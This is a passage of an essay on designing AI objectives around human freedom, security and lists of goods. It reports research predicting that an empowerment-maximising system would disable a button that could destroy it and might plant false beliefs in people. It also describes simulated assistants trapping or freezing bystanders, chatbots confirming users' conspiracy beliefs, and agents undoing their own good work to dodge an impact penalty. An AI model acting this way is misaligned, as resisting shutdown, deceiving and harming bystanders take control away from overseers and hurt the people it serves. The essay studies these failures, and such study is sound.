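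Their result about off switches is more worrying. The system would usually let people pause it, because pausing it is one more thing they can do. But it would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help for good. In one of their examples, the system's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100. The system leaves the pause button working as long as the chance of her pressing it in any period is below about 1 in 11, but it disables the destroy button unless the chance of her pressing it is negligible.

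Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since the system resists only when resisting increases human power as the objective measures it. That seems too generous, because the calculation depends on the system's own estimate of how much people need it, and they acknowledge elsewhere that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world. On Pettit's account of freedom, a helper that nobody can dismiss has the kind of unaccountable power that makes people unfree, even if it never uses that power badly and gives them plenty of options.

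They also expect the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. For example, it might tell two neighbours who distrust each other that each has already agreed to share a car. Both could then get to more places, and the score would go up. They suggest penalising the system for leaving people with wrong beliefs about how others behave.

Dependence on the system also needs a correction. Plan C gives the woman 2.70 bits only while the system works. If she gives up driving and forgets how to arrange things for herself, she could end up with much less than she started with. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that at any step it might break down, or even turn against the people it serves. It would then have a reason to keep her in practice. These predictions are all theoretical, and the 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

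### Useless options, harmful options and people who want fewer

Pattanaik and Xu's count rises when someone replaces the drive to the daughter's house with trips to two cash machines, and so does Heitzig and Potham's measure if the trips are equally reliable. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem in an appendix, noting that some goals come in many more variations than others. Their alternative is to replace the list of goals with every possible state of the world. But then the result depends on how finely the system's model divides up the world. If it distinguishes 30 parking spaces at the supermarket, being able to choose among them is worth 4.9 bits, more than all 16 of the woman's activities combined.

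They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating those weights as the system learns about her. That would deal with the problem of the parking spaces, but it would also give the system a reason to change what she wants, as in the case of the outings.

Harmful options count as well. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to give someone dangerous means only if it thinks she almost certainly won't hurt herself with them, because an injury would reduce her power later. It would be even more reluctant if she might hurt other people. This seems right for a loaded gun or a fast car, but it doesn't help with harms that leave a person's options intact. If the system found a website where strangers made cruel remarks about a widow's husband, being able to read it would count as another option for her, and the misery it caused would count only if it stopped her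 from doing something else.

Some people want fewer choices, and some of the best things people do with their freedom, such as making a promise, involve giving up part of it. The woman might prefer plan B because she is tired of arranging her own life. If she asked to move, the system would probably agree in the end, since living in the flat is one of the goals she might have, but it would reasonably ask her to confirm first because the move is hard to reverse. It would have little reason to suggest the flat unprompted, though, because the flat has the lowest score of the three. It would also tend to rate a recovering gambler as less powerful after he had asked every casino in town to turn him away, at least until it took account of what the ban would save him.

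### When helping one person gets in another's way

An assistant that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal, and whenever they reached one, a new goal appeared. The researchers trained an assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence over what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

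| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant was trained neither to harm the bystander nor to avoid harming her. In some layouts it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In others the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her didn't help the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever she moved near the user.

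Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The bystander ends up with less influence if the assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user but hurt the bystander, and the bystander doesn't gain enough from everything else it does. The same thing could happen in the woman's village. Suppose one volunteer driver takes people to choir, and her system books him every Tuesday for the rest of the year in case she wants to go. This gives her an option by taking one away from another singer who can't drive.

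The assistant trained on empowerment has the lower rates in the table, so these results don't favour serving a person's goals instead. The gap is largest when the assistant can freeze people. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation models the bystander as moving at random.

The exact percentages depend on the comparison with an assistant that moves boxes at random. A random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so leaving her in the corner counts as a loss of influence, even though she would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The figures are therefore better evidence that the objective makes a difference than of how often real assistants would harm anyone.

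An obvious remedy is to count the bystander too. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's objective also counts everyone, and gives more weight to whoever has least, so it would presumably leave the driver free on some Tuesdays, and the woman might then doubt that the assistant was working for her.

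### Losing agency while keeping every option

A person can also lose control of her life without losing any options. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this will tend to happen even with a truthful system that does what people intend. They start from the fact that outside influences, including AI systems, partly shape people's intentions. As with the woman's outings, a system scored on people's approval can raise its score by simplifying their goals, which is often easier than solving their problems. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers have to protect agency with a separate term in the system's objective.

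They illustrate this with a simulation of someone who repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. Random outside influences change how much she values each action, but over 10,000 rounds she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends whichever action it estimates she values most and slightly increases the value she places on it. Although each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, she ends up choosing a single action almost every time, presumably because the random influences tend to cancel out while the nudges keep favouring the action she already values most.

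The simulation shows that such a mechanism is possible, but the researchers built in the feedback that drives it. Real people get bored, and their friends persuade them to do other things. When the researchers limited how far the system could change the value of an option, the simulated person kept using all four options. Their proposed agency term is stricter. It adds up the value of all the goals open to a person, and it can penalise the loss of one goal so heavily that no gain elsewhere makes up for it. The researchers count only goals that promote the person's well-being, which would exclude the cash machines, but someone then has to decide which goals those are.

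The person in this simulation could still take any of the four actions, so her empowerment would stay at 2 bits. Her effective empowerment would fall almost to zero, but it would also be close to zero for a woman who had happily gone to choir every Tuesday for twenty years. Neither measure distinguishes someone whom a system has steered into a routine from someone who has found what she likes.

### Evidence from real conversations

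*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a team at Anthropic, looked for signs of lost agency in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition doesn't depend on what options she has, so a prisoner can be empowered, and a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS needn't be any less empowered.

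It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude itself rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a validation test more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Typically the user wanted confirmation of a belief, such as that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against him, and Claude gave it. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that people handed over their decisions and actions in 1 in 6,000 conversations. But Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000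 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

Moderate cases were much more common. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5 percent of those about health and less than 1 percent of those about software. Some people asked Claude what to say to a partner at every step, sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

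The researchers also found signs that some people had actually been disempowered. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they immediately regretted. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

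The study doesn't show that using AI reduces people's agency overall. The researchers looked at each conversation on its own and didn't compare users with people who took the same problems elsewhere. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models might explain the increase, but so might a change in who left ratings or a greater willingness to confide in Claude.

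In the same sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. When there were signs that the harm had happened, people who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings than average, but people who had come to believe something false gave higher ones, presumably because they still believed it. Some of the approval may also reflect a real wish to let someone else decide, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself.

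To see whether training would make matters worse, they tested a reward model that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Training Claude on those scores would probably have done little to make its replies more or less disempowering.

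## Stability as the goal: the value of security, and systems that avoid disruption

A person can have many options and little idea how long she will keep them. Plan A gives the retired woman 16 activities but a 20 percent chance that her arrangements will break down within the year, while plan B, the serviced flat, gives her only four activities but a 95 percent chance of keeping them. Anyone who thinks plan B could be right for her has to explain why being able to rely on what she has matters so much.

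### The cost of expecting a loss

Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, observed that people, unlike animals, feel pleasure and pain in advance. He concluded that the law should protect a man's property and also let him feel sure of keeping it. He called the habit of looking ahead "expectation" and compared it to a chain joining our present life to our future one. Expectation lets us plan, and when something upsets it, we suffer a pain of disappointment separate from the loss itself.

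Much of the harm comes before any loss. Bentham noted that people who are afraid of losing what they own enjoy it less, wear themselves out with precautions, and stop working for rewards they doubt they will receive. If the woman isn't sure she will pass her next eye test and keep driving, she may not sign up for the choir's summer tour, and she may spend her Sunday drives wondering how many are left.

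*Being Sure and Living Well* (Daemen 2022) quotes John Stuart Mill, who called security "the most vital of all interests". Mill argued that if someone stronger could take everything from us in the next instant, only the pleasure of the present moment would be worth anything to us. His argument is convincing for a life with no security at all, but the woman has at least an 80 percent chance of keeping her arrangements under every plan. It doesn't settle how much she should give up to raise that chance to 95 percent.

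The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit gave a more everyday argument in 2007, which Daemen summarises. They treated insecurity as a disadvantage in its own right. Someone afraid of being attacked in the street may take taxis everywhere or stop going out, so she loses money or company because of the danger even if nobody attacks her. Stress can also damage her health and make it harder for her to play and plan.

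### Keeping the same things

These arguments are about security, the prospect of enjoying a good in future. Stability also includes continuity, which means keeping the particular things one already has. Daemen separates the two with the example of someone who has signed a contract for a job starting next month, so she has security of a job she doesn't yet hold. The two can also differ in a way that matters more for an AI system. A system could make sure that someone always had a dog by replacing each one as soon as it grew old. Her enjoyment of dogs would be very secure, but she would never keep the same dog for long.

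In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, describe his two reasons. The first is that a valuable thing deserves to be valued as the particular thing it is. Someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the statue as a mere container for beauty. The second is that things matter to people because of a special relation to them, as a wedding dress does to the woman who wore it. A more expensive dress couldn't replace it, because she didn't get married in it.

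Cohen thought other considerations could outweigh the bias. Pugh and colleagues describe a family who could replace their old, arthritic dog with a livelier puppy. On Cohen's view, they have a reason to keep the old dog. If it were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to let it go, but they would still have reason to regret the loss.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) raises several difficulties for Cohen's principle. If you are enjoying a pleasant sensation and could have a slightly better one instead, you have no reason to keep the first, even though it exists and is good in itself. A chalk drawing on a pavement is valuable too, but we needn't preserve it for ever. And if a library had replaced a lost book by Aristotle with a later imitation, it should want the original back, but Cohen's principle gives it a reason to keep the imitation. Nebel prefers to ground conservatism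 in concern for beings whose lives can go well or badly.

The wedding dress is a better guide than the statue for a theory of welfare, because destroying a statue isn't bad for the statue. Keeping this particular house, choir and dog may well be part of what is good for the woman. Nebel's point about sensations suggests that the same isn't true of comfort, since nobody needs to keep a particular warm bath.

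### A risk that never comes true

A hedonist can accept most of the case for security, since fear is unpleasant and losses usually hurt. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, defines security roughly as a person's probability of enjoying at least a given good. To test whether security is good for a person beyond its effects, he imagines three women who each have a heart scan on their thirtieth birthday.

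Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but because of a laboratory mix-up, her doctors tell her she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. The chance of surviving ten years with the defect is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Ava and Bao both survive the ten years, and then all three women die in a car accident on their fortieth birthday. Their ten years look the same from the outside, with the same choices and successes.

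The case separates three senses of security.

| | Actual chance of staying alive | Chance she believes she has | Feeling of calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Low | Low | No |
| Bao | Low | High | Yes |
| Carol | High | High | Yes |

Most of us would choose Carol's life over Bao's. Herington agrees that we should if we are choosing in advance, because Bao will probably die young. But he concludes that the two lives, judged once they are over, were equally good, and that only Ava was worse off. On his view, calm is good for a person because it feels good, and believing she is safe is good for her because it lets her make plans. He thinks how safe she actually is matters only because of its effects.

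Herington considers several arguments that the actual chance matters in itself. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued that people want to be free from risk, so a risk frustrates a desire even if it never causes harm. Few of us regret paying for insurance we never used. Herington replies that this depends on which desires count. If they are the desires of a fully informed person, then a fully informed Bao would know that her heart was never going to fail, and would have no reason to mind the risk. If they are a person's actual desires, then satisfying a desire can benefit someone who never finds out, which he thinks is implausible. If you hope that a stranger on a train finds you attractive, and she does, but you both get off without speaking, he doubts that your life has gone any better.

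His reply about informed desires seems right, but his reply about actual desires will not persuade everyone. Anyone who thinks it is bad for the retired woman to receive forged phone calls from her daughter, even if she never learns the truth, already accepts that whether she gets what she wants can affect her welfare without her knowledge, and could say the same about Bao.

Philip Pettit's work suggests another argument, that some goods exist only if they would survive a change of circumstances. A companion who would drop you if you lost your money isn't a friend, even if he treats you well now. But Herington points out that surviving such a change isn't the same as being secure. If you are almost certain to stay rich, you can rely on your companion's attention for life, but he still isn't your friend.

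Stephen John made the most direct case in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being* (2011). As Herington sets it out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is worse off if she can't make reasonable plans.
2. A plan is reasonable only if the beliefs it depends on are likely to be true.
3. Every plan depends on the belief that she will stay alive and well enough to carry it out.
4. So someone whose survival is in serious danger can't make reasonable plans, and is worse off for it, whether or not she knows about the danger.

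Herington answers with a fourth woman, Dina, who is healthy but wrongly believes she has Ava's defect. She makes only short, hasty plans and achieves little. Her actual safety doesn't help her plan, because she can only plan from what she believes. Bao plans as well as Carol, so if planning is good in itself because it exercises a person's will or turns success into an achievement, Bao has that good in full. Plans based on true beliefs are more likely to work, but that makes actual safety useful, not good in itself.

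### Whether the three should match

Daemen accepts Herington's answer to John. She says that being certain to have a house tomorrow doesn't make anyone better off today. But she doubts that planning requires a belief in one's own safety, because plans can be conditional. The woman can plan to join the choir's tour if she still has her licence in June. She can make that plan unless she is convinced she will have lost the licence by then.

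Daemen instead thinks the belief is useful because it saves effort. A person who expects to keep a good doesn't waste time and money preparing to lose it, and can prepare to make the most of it. This works properly only if she is right. Someone who wrongly believes he will always be healthy saves money by not buying medical insurance, but then can't pay for treatment when he falls ill.

Herington finds the value of calm harder to judge. Fear is unpleasant and can stop people sleeping or concentrating, but it also makes them alert. Someone with a false sense of security may be too slow to run from a robber. Herington thinks it is best to have accurate beliefs and stay calm anyway.

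In Daemen's ideal, a person is fully secure in a good if she will in fact enjoy it, believes that she will, and isn't afraid of losing it. *Just to be sure?* (Daemen, 2024) gives the example of a tenant who knows that her landlord intends to keep letting to her and who isn't afraid of losing her home.

Daemen and Herington disagree less than they seem to. Daemen mostly argues that false security leads to harm later, and Herington can accept this because he is asking only what is good for a person in itself. They disagree about her further suggestion that a true belief in one's security is worth more than a false one, even if nobody ever acts on it. This is the same dispute as the one about the experience machine, and people will probably take the same side in both.

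### False reassurance

The difference between the three senses matters in practice for an AI system. Asking a person how safe she feels is much easier than estimating how safe she is, so felt security is the obvious proxy for designers to use.

Under plan A, the woman's comfort is 5 while her arrangements last and 0 if they break down. If the system tells her about the risk, worry reduces her comfort to 4.5, but she puts her name down for a serviced flat, so a breakdown leaves her at 3 instead of 0. Her expected comfort is then 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.2. If the system tells her that everything is fine, her expected comfort is 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. She does better with the warning, but a system rewarded for how safe she feels during the year will reassure her. A system rewarded for how likely she thinks her arrangements are to last would do the same.

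Herington's conclusion does not support such a reward, because it is about how good a life was once it is over, while a system has to choose before anyone knows how things will turn out. Bao was extremely lucky. If a system kept a thousand women in her position happily ignorant, about 970 of them would die within ten years, including any whom a surgeon could have saved.

Designers could instead penalise the gap between the chance a person believes she has and her actual chance. But if the woman were too pessimistic, the system could close the gap by making her arrangements less reliable. So the objective also needs to reward the actual chance. Someone other than the system should probably check its estimate of that chance, since the system could also improve its score by overestimating it.

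### How security can make a life worse

Even when the facts, beliefs and feelings all match, Daemen thinks a person can have too much security. As a student she shared a house with twelve other people, with dinners every night and a party every month. She can't imagine a better way to have lived at the time, but she would have been worse off if she had been bound to stay there after graduating. Good news is also less pleasing to someone who was already sure of it, and people enjoy some fears, such as the fear they feel just before telling someone they love them. A life without insecurity might also leave people with few difficulties to overcome, and so less to achieve.

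Part of this problem disappears if we guarantee someone the option of having a thing rather than the thing itself. Daemen considers this reply herself, noting that being sure she could stay in the house would not have stopped her from leaving. For the retired woman, a guaranteed place at the serviced flat that she can take up whenever she likes would be better than moving there now, and would give her freedom as well as stability. But the guarantee can't restore the surprise, and a system that keeps making change in her life less likely could make her next ten years rather dull.

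### Penalties for changing the world

AI researchers came to stability by working on a different problem, how to stop machines from breaking things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) describes a robot that has to cross a room as fast as possible, with a vase in the way. Unless its objective accounts for the vase, the robot has no reason to go around it, and nobody can list everything in a house that it shouldn't break. A rule against irreversible actions would be too strict, because it would stop the robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

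Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, therefore subtracted an impact penalty from the system's reward:

r − β · d(x; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, x is the state of the world after the system's action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far x departs from b, and β sets the weight of that departure. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

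A simple choice for d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be how easily the system can reach state y from state x, where 1 means it certainly can and 0 means it never can. The penalty is then 1 − R(x; b). But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the system does anything irreversible, so it gives a robot that has broken one vase no reason to spare the others.

Relative reachability deals with this by counting all the states that the system's action has put out of reach:

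d(x; b) = average over all states s of max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

In one of the researchers' test grids, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the system pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back from there, but it will then be standing on the other side, so neither route lets it restore the exact starting position. The simple penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, and the system takes the shorter one.

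Relative reachability changes this. Suppose the grid has ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and that eight remain reachable after the push to the right but only four after the push into the corner. The penalties are 0.2 and 0.6. If β is 10, the push into the corner loses 4 more points than the push to the right, so the longer route is worthwhile if the extra time takes off only a point or two.

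Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised the idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. Instead of asking which states the system can still reach, it gives the system a set of extra goals and asks how well it could do at each of them:

d(x; b) = average over goals g of | V_g(b) − V_g(x) |

V_g(x) is the highest total reward the system could earn from state x if g were its only goal. In the box grid, one such goal might reward having the box in the middle. The system could still achieve it after pushing the box to the right, but not after pushing it into the corner, so that move again has the higher penalty.

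The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Relative reachability would not penalise a push that opened a passage to a new part of the grid, but Turner's measure would.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a version that compares actions and adjusts for scale. It adds up the sizes of the changes across all the extra goals and divides by the total the system could earn if it did nothing at this step. Suppose a household robot has three extra goals: a tidy kitchen, a watered garden and a clear hall. If it does nothing now, it could go on to earn 6, 4 and 10. If it leaves a new hosepipe in the hall, it could earn 6, 7 and 5. The changes are 0, 3 and 5, so the penalty is 8/20 = 0.4, and part of it is for making the garden easier to water. Penalizing gains as well as losses helps to discourage a system from accumulating power, but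 it also discourages improvements.

### Choosing the baseline

Each of these measures needs a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues showed that an apparently sensible choice can produce strange behaviour. They compared three.

| Baseline | What the system compares the world with | What can go wrong | In the woman's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system began work | It blocks changes that people want | She wants to cut down an old apple tree, and the system hides the saw |
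| Doing nothing at all | The world as it would be if the system had never acted | It undoes its own good work | It rescues her letters from the recycling, then puts them back |
| Doing nothing at the last step | The world as it would be without the system's latest action | It can miss delayed effects | It leaves the bath running, and by the time the floor floods, the flood is part of the baseline |

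One experiment tested the starting state as a baseline on a grid representing a restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. With this baseline, the system took the sushi off the belt, even though it could have reached its own goal just as quickly without doing so.

In another grid, a vase sat on a conveyor belt and would break if it reached the end. The system earned a reward for taking the vase off. When it was penalized for departures from a baseline in which it never acted, it kept losing points for the intact vase, because the vase would have broken in that baseline. So the system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

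Comparing only with the last step avoids both problems, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway and the system is penalized only once for saving the vase. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues work out what would happen from both states if the system did nothing from then on. They tested every combination, and with this baseline both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all the failures. The simple penalty failed on the box grid with every baseline. The researchers built these tiny worlds to expose particular faults and didn't claim to have found every one.

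The baseline itself may be bad, and better engineering won't fix that. Suppose the woman's nephew has been quietly taking £200 a month from her account. Under either baseline of doing nothing, a system incurs no penalty for leaving the payments alone, because they would have happened anyway, and it may incur one for stopping them. The starting-state baseline could give it a reason to stop them, but only because they move the world away from how it was when the system began work. It would have the same reason to block the woman's gifts to her daughter, because none of the three baselines distinguishes theft from gifts.

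Bentham faced the same problem and accepted that the principle of security requires a legislator to maintain the existing distribution of property everywhere, including in Russia, where the person working the land was a slave. He would have let the law redistribute some property when its owner died, because the dead have no expectations to disappoint. McPherson argues in *Existential Conservatism* that Cohen's egalitarian politics conflict with his wish to preserve what exists. But Cohen's bias applies only to valuable things, so it gives nobody a reason to preserve the nephew's payments. Unless designers add the same restriction, an impact penalty also discourages changes to things that have no value.

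### From grids to language models

The original form of attainable utility preservation doesn't transfer easily to today's AI agents. As Overman and Bayati point out, it requires designers to calculate the best the system could do at every extra goal, and it gives them no principled way to choose the size of the penalty. Their own method replaces the extra goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller language models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. It then adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, after each action:

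new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below α, as long as the default is safe and the system chooses it whenever λ is large enough. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm closely matched the targets set by α.

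That is much better than choosing β by guesswork, but whether it protects stability depends on how designers define harm. If they count only broken software or violations of a game's ethical rules, the method will control nothing else. And there may be no safe default for the woman, because she will also lose the house if nothing is done about her leaking roof.

### Valuing her goods by their chance of lasting

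A different kind of objective starts with the things that are good for her and asks how likely she is to keep them. If good i is worth vᵢ to her and has a probability pᵢ of lasting, the system maximises

Σ vᵢ · pᵢ

This uses Herington's definition of security directly, in the sense of the woman's actual chance. The values are essential because a system that maximised only the probabilities would choose plan B for her. It would rank a plan that left her with one activity even higher, if that activity had a 99 percent chance of lasting, since having fewer activities makes them easier to keep.

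When values are included, the actual chance matters only because of the goods it brings, and Herington's conclusion supports this. The comfort objective already works this way, and plan C ranks highest under it.

Designers who think security deserves more weight can make the objective averse to risk. The table compares three ways to do this, again treating comfort as zero if the arrangements break down.

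| Plan | Expected comfort | Expected square root of comfort | Expected comfort minus 1.5 standard deviations | Average over the worst tenth of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own home, still drives | 4.00 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B: serviced flat | 6.65 | 2.51 | 4.36 | 3.5 |
| C: own home, system does nearly everything | 8.10 | 2.70 | 4.05 | 0 |

Taking square roots makes each extra point of comfort count for less than the one before, so a plan gains less from being very comfortable when it works. The system still chooses plan C, but it would now switch to plan B if plan C's chance of lasting fell below 0.84, compared with 0.74 when it maximised expected comfort.

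Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how much outcomes vary, from each plan's average ranks plan B first. But this formula also penalises unexpectedly good outcomes. If one plan offered a guaranteed comfort of 7, and another offered a nine in ten chance of 7 and a one in ten chance of 12, the formula would give the first plan 7 and the second 5.25, although the second can never turn out worse.

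Judging the plans only by their worst tenth of outcomes also favours plan B, and is much like setting a minimum level. But it ranks plans A and C equally, because both leave her with nothing in those cases.

These formulas differ in how much good the woman should give up for reliability. That depends partly on what she wants, so studying her arrangements more closely cannot settle which formula to use. Designers also need to check whether her utilities already include her attitude to risk. They do if the system learned them by offering her gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. A further penalty for risk would then count that attitude twice and make the system more cautious than she is.

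None of these objectives protects continuity. If a new choir were as good as her present one and slightly more likely to survive the winter, every formula above would score moving higher than staying. To respect Cohen's bias, the system could require a replacement to be better than the existing good by some margin, which might grow with the years she had spent on it. She should be able to waive the margin so that it doesn't count against a change she wants.

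### What an impact penalty protects

An impact penalty might seem to serve the same purpose as these objectives, with the advantage that nobody has to list what she values. It could protect the box of old photographs that nobody thought to mention, and the pencil marks on the door frame that record her daughter's height.

The penalty protects the pencil marks in the same way as everything else in the house, though. The averages in the formulas give equal weight to every state and every extra goal unless designers set different weights, so the marks may count for no more than the arrangement of tins in a cupboard. With either do-nothing baseline, the penalty also covers only what the system changes. If a storm loosens the tiles on her roof, the penalty gives the system no reason to call a roofer, because the damage would happen anyway. A system that values her goods by their chance of lasting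 would have a reason to call one.

Impact penalties also don't account for who can reverse a change. In the standard formulas, R and V describe what the *system* could do if it acted as well as possible. Moving all of the woman's papers into an account that only the system can open adds almost no penalty, because the system can move them back at any time. She can't, and her access now depends entirely on the software. An impact penalty therefore captures none of Herington's three senses of security. It comes closest to continuity, but it preserves the state of the world and the system's own abilities, without giving special weight to her attachments or peace of mind.

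Some recent proposals have the system ask the person first. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends that personal AI agents ask for confirmation before irreversible or high-impact actions, keep a log of their actions, and be able to undo them. It would hold even a low-risk scheduling assistant to strong standards of reversibility and consent. Asking deals with the apple tree more simply than any choice of baseline, because the woman can say she wants it gone. Asking wouldn't help with the roof unless the system also had a reason to tell her about the tiles.

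## Several goods at once: lists of what makes a life go well, and how developers use them

A system needs some way to decide what is worth telling the retired woman, and a list of goods can supply one. If the list includes shelter, friendship and health, the system has a reason to mention the loose tiles, the friend who has stopped ringing and the eye test she keeps putting off.

The main argument for a list is that any single good seems to leave something out. A system that promotes only comfort could forge calls from a woman's daughter. One that only counts options could replace her visits to her daughter with trips to cash machines, and one that maximises only security would favour giving her a single, very reliable activity. In each case, it is easy to name the good the system left out.

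Ordinary opinion also supports a list. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin 2025) quotes Fletcher's remark that people asked what they want for their loved ones typically list several things, without thinking that they all come down to one value. People also defend different goods with equal conviction, as Huxley's Savage and Controller do. This is weaker evidence, because two people could agree that only happiness matters and still disagree about whether freedom or stability produces more of it. Their disagreement would support a list only if it continued after they had agreed on how everyone would feel. Experiments on the experience machine suggest that many people would still disagree at that point.

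### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Martha Nussbaum set out the best-known list in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Like Sen, she thinks in terms of capabilities, meaning real opportunities.

| Capability | What a person should be able to do | In the retired woman's life |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live to a normal age | Someone would find her soon if she fell |
| Bodily health | Be well nourished and adequately housed | The roof keeps the rain out |
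| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, safe from violence | She can walk home after choir |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Learn, create and have enjoyable experiences | She can sing and borrow books |
| Emotions | Love and grieve, without fear blighting her life | She can stay close to her daughter |
| Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it | She decides whether to move |
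| Affiliation | Live with others and have their respect | Her doctor talks to her, not over her |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals and plants | She can keep a dog and a garden |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy leisure | She has time for bridge |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work | Her nephew can't empty her account |

Every entry is something a person is able to do, so freedom is part of all of them, and it is the focus of some, such as practical reason. The woman can have the capability for play without ever playing bridge. Comfort is only part of one entry, the one on the senses. Stability has no entry of its own, although most of the ten capabilities would be worth little to her if she might lose them tomorrow.

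Nussbaum offered the list as a minimum that governments owe to every citizen, not as a complete account of welfare. Someone could have all ten capabilities and still have a disappointing life. Designers who made the list an AI system's whole objective would be using it for something she didn't intend.

### Five tests for a good

Nussbaum's list doesn't by itself show what its entries have in common. Reichlin tries to explain this for objective lists in general. He argues that the goods on a list are all desirable, by which he means that they pass five tests.

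1. Most people want the thing most of the time.
2. Most people who get it are glad to have it, even if they didn't want it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives lasts.
4. It can benefit people who haven't noticed it, and they can usually come to see that it does.
5. People miss it badly when they lose it, even if they never particularly enjoyed it.

Reichlin thinks six goods pass all five tests: close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, health, and autonomy or freedom. People who have always been able to travel and speak their minds may seldom think about these freedoms, but they notice at once when a government takes them away. Revenge fails the third test, because many people want it but the satisfaction soon fades. Reichlin suspects that pleasure fails for the same reason, unless it is the satisfaction that comes with having one of the other goods. He doesn't discuss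 stability, but it would probably pass, since people tend to notice that they could rely on something only when they no longer can. A critic could reply that they miss the thing itself rather than being able to rely on it.

The third test is useful for judging AI products. In the trials of relationship-seeking chatbots, people grew more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. They might miss it badly if it disappeared, but it wasn't giving them lasting satisfaction.

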